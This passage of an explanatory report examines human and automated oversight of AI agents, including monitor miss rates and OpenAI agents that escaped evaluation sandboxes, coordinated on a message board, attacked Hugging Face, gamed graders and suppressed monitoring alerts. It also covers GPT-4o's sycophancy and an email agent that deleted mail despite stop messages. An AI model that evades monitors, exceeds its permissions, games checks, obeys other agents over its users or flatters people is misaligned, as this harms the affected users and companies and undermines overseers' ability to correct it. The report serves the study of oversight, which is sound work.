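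Not everyone took these shortcuts. One developer approved every line of any code that other teams' systems depended on, while others let agents work freely on prototypes. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, likewise finds that professionals keep control of their agents rather than simply trusting the output. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) finds that developers put most of their supervision into planning to reduce the amount needed later. They also keep the plan available to the agent throughout, because agents tend to lose track of the product's direction.

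Usage figures fit this account. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. Developers evidently read some of what they are asked to approve, but careful planning protects them only if the agent follows the plan.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions as closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can miss the resulting harm, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. The figure may make developers look more careless than they are, since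 it includes those who often did this for only one type of action, and some types are nearly harmless.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than developers who did not. This suggests that warning people about incidents will not be enough to make them review actions carefully. It doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, because people who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

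The amount of code makes full review hard even for willing reviewers. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. At 300 lines an hour, reading 15,000 lines takes 50 hours. The paper also cites an experiment in which agents helped people finish a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. These people lost most of their advantage when they later had to extend the program without the agent.

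The case study follows a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used an agent to build a healthcare platform that is now in use. She could not review the code, so she turned each confirmed fault into a test and added the lessons to a rulebook for the agent. This should stop old faults from returning, but somebody still has to find each new one. Thirteen of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026) worried about subtle bugs that pass review, which was the most common worry.

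### A classifier in place of the approval prompt

Claude Code's auto mode hands most approvals to an automated monitor, a language model that classifies each proposed action as allowed or blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users were accepting 93% of permission prompts anyway. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

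A fast filter first decides whether to block an action, erring towards blocking. If it flags the action, the classifier checks it again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

| Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
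| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorised actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy a proposed change has not authorised it to overwrite the project's shared history.

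False alarms are less disruptive here than in a system that sends every alarm to a reviewer. Claude Code returns a blocked action to the agent with the reason, and the agent usually finds another way. Claude Code turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, 10,000 harmless calls would cause about 40 retries and few interruptions.

The miss rate is less certain. It was measured at 17% on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

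Auto mode also lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because users can review such edits later. The classifier would therefore never check an edit that introduced a wrong tax formula. It takes over stopping destructive or unauthorised actions, but the user and the tests still have to check the work itself.

Anthropic at first described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. When it made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, it had evidence that few people do. Users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

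Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. They stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

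Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is some direct evidence of the fatigue that *Oversight Has a Capacity* only modelled, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and an engineer working on a live customer database would probably check commands more carefully. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in this experiment.

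Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Despite the favourable results, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

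### Failures that earlier tests missed

A classifier that checks one action at a time can miss an agent's overall direction. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model that OpenAI trained to work alone for very long periods and then released to a limited group inside the company. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

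In one case, the model had been told to share its results only on an internal channel, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on a public site, despite restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already used the method, and several later record-setting entries cite it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem and kept trying after a safeguard blocked it.

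The company's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. A short test can easily miss behaviour that is likely in a long run. If a model has a 0.1% chance of breaking a limit at each step, the chance of at least one breach is about 2% in a 20-step test and about 86% in a 2,000-step run.

OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to build new evaluations. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and it trained this model to retain them. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory so far. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and ask the user whether to continue.

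OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases, but it gives no percentages. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, which makes the comparison less exact. Replaying known incidents also gives little evidence about kinds of failure that OpenAI has not yet seen.

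Classifying the misses as low severity is questionable. In one of them, the model's commands had stopped responding, so it tried to end every process it had permission to end on the machine. The command timed out before it took effect. An engineer assessing the monitor should judge this miss by what the command would have done, because the timeout prevented the damage and the monitor did not.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It also said that improvement on the incident-based evaluations had led to safer behaviour in use. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and the company has since adjusted it to interrupt less. How well the safeguards work will depend partly on users, who must make a decision at each pause and could start choosing "continue" out of habit if false alarms are frequent.

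### Right answers by the wrong method

A scientific result is worth little if nobody can defend the method behind it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork done for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. The scientists there were building tests of whether coding agents could do ordinary laboratory work. They generally examined an agent's outputs and logs after it had finished.

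One task used video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's answer fell within the allowed margin, so it passed. When the team examined the agent's method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the group, and that fly happened to be close to the group's average. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

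Auditing the records of agents takes time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. Reading those messages at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, far longer than looking up the answer.

The lab's lead researcher looked for a few signs specific to the task instead of trying to follow everything. In another analysis, the agent had to work out when each of a fly's legs was on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions immediately shows whether the data make sense. But this check misses a subtler error. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another common language, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without allowing for this, every label shifts by one video frame, yet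 the program runs without errors and the plot still looks right.

The team also disagreed about how much to tell the agent beforehand. Detailed instructions prevent mistakes, but they can supply so much of the method that success is no longer evidence of what the agent can do. Sparse instructions leave the agent to make more assumptions. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but it used more tokens with detailed ones and so cost more. Ordinary users who write detailed instructions also spend the time that delegating was meant to save.

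Passi and Singh conclude that a person can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see clearly what it is doing and have real control over it. They want organisations that deploy agents to decide in advance who may stop one, and to give that person time and training. The lab was a favourable setting for oversight because its scientists knew the right method and were deliberately looking for failures. Someone using an agent to meet a deadline would probably have accepted the single fly.

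### Errors that nobody recorded

When a user accepts a wrong result, the log looks the same as when the result is right. A fall in recorded problems can therefore mean either that the agent has improved or that its mistakes have become harder to notice.

Anthropic found that, among its own employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. If its mistakes became more convincing, both Claude and the employees might overlook more of them, and both figures would improve. The agent probably did get better, but these figures don't reliably measure by how much.

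Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests from customers' agents into a single session, so it analyses each tool call alone. This analysis would miss harm that builds up over many acceptable steps, as in OpenAI's incidents. The records also understate oversight if a customer has people check the work later, outside Anthropic's view.

Companies also choose which results to publish about products they sell. An outside auditor with access to the records could at least calculate the percentages that OpenAI left out. More accurate logs would still not reveal an error that neither the user nor the monitor recognised.

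A company could find some of those errors by counting how much accepted work engineers later repair or withdraw. This would miss faults that nobody discovers, so experts would also need to redo a random sample of accepted tasks by an independent method. A random sample would probably miss one harmful action among 100,000, but ordinary mistakes in accepted work are probably much more common. If 2% of accepted tasks contained a serious error, a sample of 200 tasks would include about four of them.

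## Investigations of accidents

Some errors are discovered only because they do enough damage to prompt an investigation. The most detailed account of such a case involving AI agents concerns a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure their full ability, it switched off some safeguards for two of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but agents got online, found one another through an improvised message board and entered Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. They copied four private code repositories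 and obtained passwords and keys. The research model did most of the damage.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

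### Behaviour that training had rewarded

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. One task required an agent to publish a post that showed a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and earned the reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not read. It obtained the original program, copied it and also earned the reward. When OpenAI later searched the records of one training run, it found that agents had probed beyond their limits more often as the run went on.

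Some agents left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves, and other agents found the notes and began to reply. Serious cases of unauthorised messaging, such as agents passing each other data, rose sharply during the run, but a simple count of messages would have missed this because the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level.

Broken tasks also contributed. On May 8, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents that it had no permitted way to open. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake, and the agent kept looking for a way to reach the documents. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note asking whether any other agent had it. That note became the first message on the board.

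ExploitGym had the same fault on a larger scale. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of the company's models before the incident. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

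Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. Agents with hard tasks also work longer, which gives them more time to find the board, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board. But Wijk and colleagues report the agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task, as one would expect from the experiments with impossible coding tasks.

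The scoring gave agents no reason to admit failure. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted failure or got caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a Fortune article. Knox considers this a probable cause of the behaviour. However, marks in an evaluation do not change the model, so they could affect the agents only through expectations the agents had formed in earlier training or by reading about the test.

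The agents were partly wrong about how the grader worked. They had quickly found a shortcut to the answers, but after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed the grader would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so much of the attack was an attempt to get around a check that OpenAI's grader did not make.

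### How agents overcame their own doubts

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined anyway. Wijk and colleagues think they did so because they believed the group's research would be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents.

In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it reasoned that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

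Activity on the board also led to more activity. A few hours after the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. Later arrivals therefore had more to find and more help to offer. Stopping a single agent at that stage would have left its discoveries available to all the others.

Some agents refused to take part and left, and others argued against particular steps. Automatically alerting a person to such refusals could provide an early warning. OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and is expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These graders address the scoring problem directly because they can give an honest stop a higher score than a failed attempt to cheat.

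### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene before the attack.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The tests and training continued, and the leaders who later handled the July incident did not know how significant the board was |
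| June 27 | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a server that supplied software | Staff took the server offline, removed credentials and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
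| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later and had blocked new ones by July 20 |

The repair in early July dealt with the server but did not change the agents' behaviour. Staff blocked the routes they knew about, but the same kinds of agents returned to the same kinds of tasks, and by 00:06 UTC on July 8 agents had reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood even the later attack mainly as a security issue, and only afterwards as the result of models using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks.

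Different people at OpenAI also knew different parts of the explanation. The team in May had seen agents communicating, and the responders in June had linked the message board to the evaluation. The leaders who handled the damage in July did not know that the board existed. If they had known what both earlier groups knew, they would have had good reason to doubt that rebuilding the server was enough.

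OpenAI did not end the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access on July 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

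### Pause unless the alarm is false

OpenAI has since introduced a rule for the most severe alarms from a monitor that reads agents' reasoning and actions. The monitor pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

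Under the new rule, staff would need a reason to let the test continue, whereas on June 27 they needed a reason to stop it. The change makes sense when a pause costs much less than an accident, since staff who wait until they are fairly sure that something is wrong will then usually wait too long. For example, if a needless pause wastes $50,000 of computing time and failing to stop a break-in costs $5 million, a pause is worthwhile when the alarm has more than about a 1% chance of being real.

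The rule would probably have helped on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's own cloud systems at 14:43, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor finds a problem. Even with that delay and another 30 minutes to investigate, a pause would have come by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets.

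The rule might also have stopped the evaluation on June 27. Responders had already traced the activity to agents acting outside their limits, so they could not have called the alarm false. But the rule applies only to alarms the monitor classes as severe, and that alert came from an ordinary security tool. The observation in May came from employees, not a monitor. OpenAI's new procedures also cover reports by employees, but the company is still deciding which kinds of behaviour will require which response.

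A pause does little good if people restart the system without understanding what went wrong. OpenAI stopped its cybersecurity evaluations in early July, and the attack came after it restarted them. The company says it is now setting clearer rules about who may approve a restart. It would help to require evidence about the agents as well as the server before a restart, such as a trial run in which agents given impossible tasks stop and report the problem.

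Frequent false alarms could also weaken the rule if staff start accepting weaker evidence that the next one is false. The rule also works only if the alarm reaches them. California noted in its November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had reported agents in internal use suppressing monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

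### Would the present monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says its current monitor would have detected the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, the company had used similar monitors on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

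A monitor could plausibly have raised a warning in time. Agents regained internet access about 76 hours before they first extracted private information from Hugging Face's servers, and they wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking another company with a leaked credential, "potentially outside intended scope". A monitor with access to that note should have been able to recognise the problem easily.

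But OpenAI made the claim with hindsight. For its investigation, it adjusted its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour the incident had revealed. If the monitor now in use has the same adjustments, OpenAI tested it on the cases it was adjusted to catch. The company also gives no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that paged staff about every tenth evaluation might well have paged them about this one too.

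Wijk and colleagues' investigation cannot settle the matter because the scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and planned remedies, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. An outside group could test the claim by running the monitor on a mix of ordinary evaluations and new kinds of misbehaviour, without telling OpenAI beforehand what the new kinds were.

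Earlier detection alone would not have been enough, since staff had already received warnings and let the tests continue. The monitor and the pause rule therefore have to be used together. The monitor may also be less effective on later models, since Astra has already proved harder to monitor through its reasoning.

OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary tests on ExploitGym after the incident, models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with the harness and standing instructions of OpenAI's products. If the same reduction applied to the attack, about 7 agents would have taken part instead of 700, and they might never have found each other. But a single agent started the main message board, and one agent found the credentials that gave the others access, so agents would still need to be isolated even with better instructions.

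### GPT-4o's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update despite doubts that some people had raised beforehand, because it gave more weight to favourable numbers.

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

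Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their concern. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

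The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured whether people liked the model's answers, which is close to what the new reward had trained the model to achieve. A good result therefore showed that training had worked as specified, without showing whether the specification was right. The testers applied a different standard, so their doubts were more informative than another favourable rating.

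OpenAI began the release on April 24 and finished it the next day. By April 27, it had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was fairly quick because OpenAI still had a working earlier version and could replace the model for everyone at once. However, OpenAI could not undo any decisions users had already made on the model's advice.

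Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when the test scores looked good. The second change seems more important, because testers may notice a different problem before anybody has built a test for it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

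The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, even though it had enough observations to show that she was moving across the road.

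The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before responding. Uber's engineers had added this delay to give the system time to confirm a hazard, because false alarms were making the car brake or swerve hard. At 43 miles an hour, a car travels about 19 metres in one second. The warning to the operator sounded only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

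The operator was looking down at her phone until about a second before the crash. She gripped the steering wheel just before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for reducing the number of operators in each car from two to one, rarely checking video recordings of their behavior, and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated 20 variations of the collision and found that its braking system would have prevented 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

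Uber later removed the one-second delay and changed how its software predicted movement. It reported that the new software, when run on the sensor data from the crash, would have started to brake more than four seconds before impact. The test shows that Uber fixed the faults that caused this crash. It doesn't show how the new software would handle an equally unexpected situation, a weakness it shares with OpenAI's claim about its monitor.

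Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In his criticism of oversight rules, Green warned of a similar outcome, in which the person assigned to watch a system is blamed for faults in its design.

### The Medicare portal

A warning can come months after an incident even when nobody ignores it. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

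The agent had first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another government body. It then turned to the portal, which Services Australia runs, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Because the agent was looking for data and found some, the task may have looked like a success to anyone who checked only the result.

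OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by August 12, after searching billions of past agent runs. The search came after the attack on Hugging Face, and without that attack, the earlier break-in might have stayed unknown. On September 10, the company emailed a report of the weakness to a Services Australia address for tips from the public. The agency's security team saw the message about 36 hours later and began checking it on September 14. Work to secure the portal was under way by then, and the team confirmed the weakness on September 15.

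Repairs began 87 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. Services Australia took the remaining four days, so an immediate response from the agency would have shortened the delay by less than 5%.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to tell the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1 and did not mention the incident, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing that it should have informed those affected much sooner.

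The report then took nine days to get through the government to the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. An address for public tips was a poor place to send news that an AI agent had broken into a government system, since its staff had no particular reason to expect anything urgent. Agencies can reduce this problem by publishing a contact for serious incidents and monitoring it all day.

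### The email agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on the social network X that an agent had started deleting her email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and accepts instructions through a messaging app. She had told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved.

The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was much larger. According to Yue, the agent's context filled up, so the software condensed the earlier conversation and lost her instruction to wait for approval. The agent then began to clear out the inbox. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and ended the program.

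When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply may still be consistent with her explanation, because her question reminded the agent of the instruction. For this reason, an agent's account of its own failure is poor evidence of the cause.

Yue's posts also don't make clear whether the agent read the stop messages too late or read them and carried on. Blocking its access to the mailbox would have stopped it in either case, if she could have done that from her phone. Testing on the small inbox could not have revealed the problem because that inbox never filled the agent's context window.

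### Five correction delays

The correction delays in these cases range from seconds to months.

| Case | Faulty signal | First warning | Who could act | Correction delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Training rewarded some out-of-bounds behaviour, and admitting failure scored no better than cheating | Around May 26, from an internal team | OpenAI's researchers, on-call staff and incident leaders | About 55 days from the first warning to containment; 9 from the first breach of Hugging Face |
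| GPT-4o, 2025 | User ratings favoured agreeable answers | Testers' doubts before release | Managers who approved the release | 3 days to the first fix, about 5 to full replacement |
| Uber, 2018 | Software discarded evidence of the pedestrian's movement | Sensor detection 5.6 seconds before impact | The operator | About 6 seconds, ending after the impact |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | No alarm when the agent broke in | Recorded by August 12, in a search of old runs | OpenAI, then Services Australia | 87 days until repairs began |
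| Email agent, 2026 | The agent's context lost the instruction to wait | The agent began deleting messages | The user | Probably minutes |

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly harm occurs. In Tempe, a six-second delay was too long to prevent the crash. The Medicare portal stayed open to the same attack for 87 days, but nobody has reported further damage. GPT-4o's flattery caused some harm with every conversation, so replacing the model in one day instead of five would have prevented most of that harm.

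The people who could act did not always know about the problem in time. OpenAI's team in May had information that the leaders in July needed, and GPT-4o's testers had doubts but no power to stop the release. Uber's operator could have stopped the car, but the software alerted her to the danger too late. Yue, by contrast, knew what was wrong and had the right to stop the agent, but had no reliable way to do so from her phone.

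### Hindsight, selection and self-reporting

Knowing how an accident ended makes earlier strange events look more alarming than they did at the time. Suppose a company's staff see 100 strange events a month, and only one is followed by a serious incident. Staff who let all 100 continue would be right 99 times. To judge whether they were careless, an investigator would also need to examine the 99 events that were not followed by an incident.

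Some of OpenAI's decisions are easier than others to judge without hindsight. In May, a team saw odd behaviour whose importance may not have been obvious. By June 27, responders knew that agents were scanning the internal network, and by July 7 they also knew that agents had taken administrator control of a server. Given what the company knew by then, the decision to restart is the hardest to defend, although staff had closed the routes they had found. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its summary of the same day it wrote that they "should have".

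Accidents with detailed public accounts are also unusual, because investigators often look into an agent's attack on a well-known company but rarely into wrong figures that an agent enters in a spreadsheet. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays NBC News, California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If so, the public cases are at most a third of those the company knows about.

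The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping before the attack. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. These are the opposing parties' claims, not court findings. A trial might bring out internal messages about the decisions in May and June, which OpenAI's report barely describes.

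The investigators' independence differed greatly between cases. The NTSB can legally require companies to hand over evidence, and took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, except where noted, the removals did not affect anything important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

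The outside investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. They also had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their judgment in drafting but not their main conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

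Shortly before this investigation began, METR set out what a thorough independent investigation would need. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Searching the training data would help most with the Hugging Face case, because outsiders have been least able to check OpenAI's account of how training encouraged the behaviour.

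Australia plans to make it compulsory to report harm caused by AI. Its government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, including a reporting deadline and a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Companies that report on time should receive some protection from penalties. The government has not yet decided the length of the deadline and plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

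Protecting companies that report incidents matters because a company, like an AI agent, can either admit a failure or hide it. If reporting an incident costs a company $1 million in lost business, and the regulator would discover a hidden one 10% of the time, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $10 million before reporting becomes cheaper. Protection reduces that loss of business. Giving inspectors access to the records of training and test runs raises the chance of discovery, so a smaller penalty would be enough.
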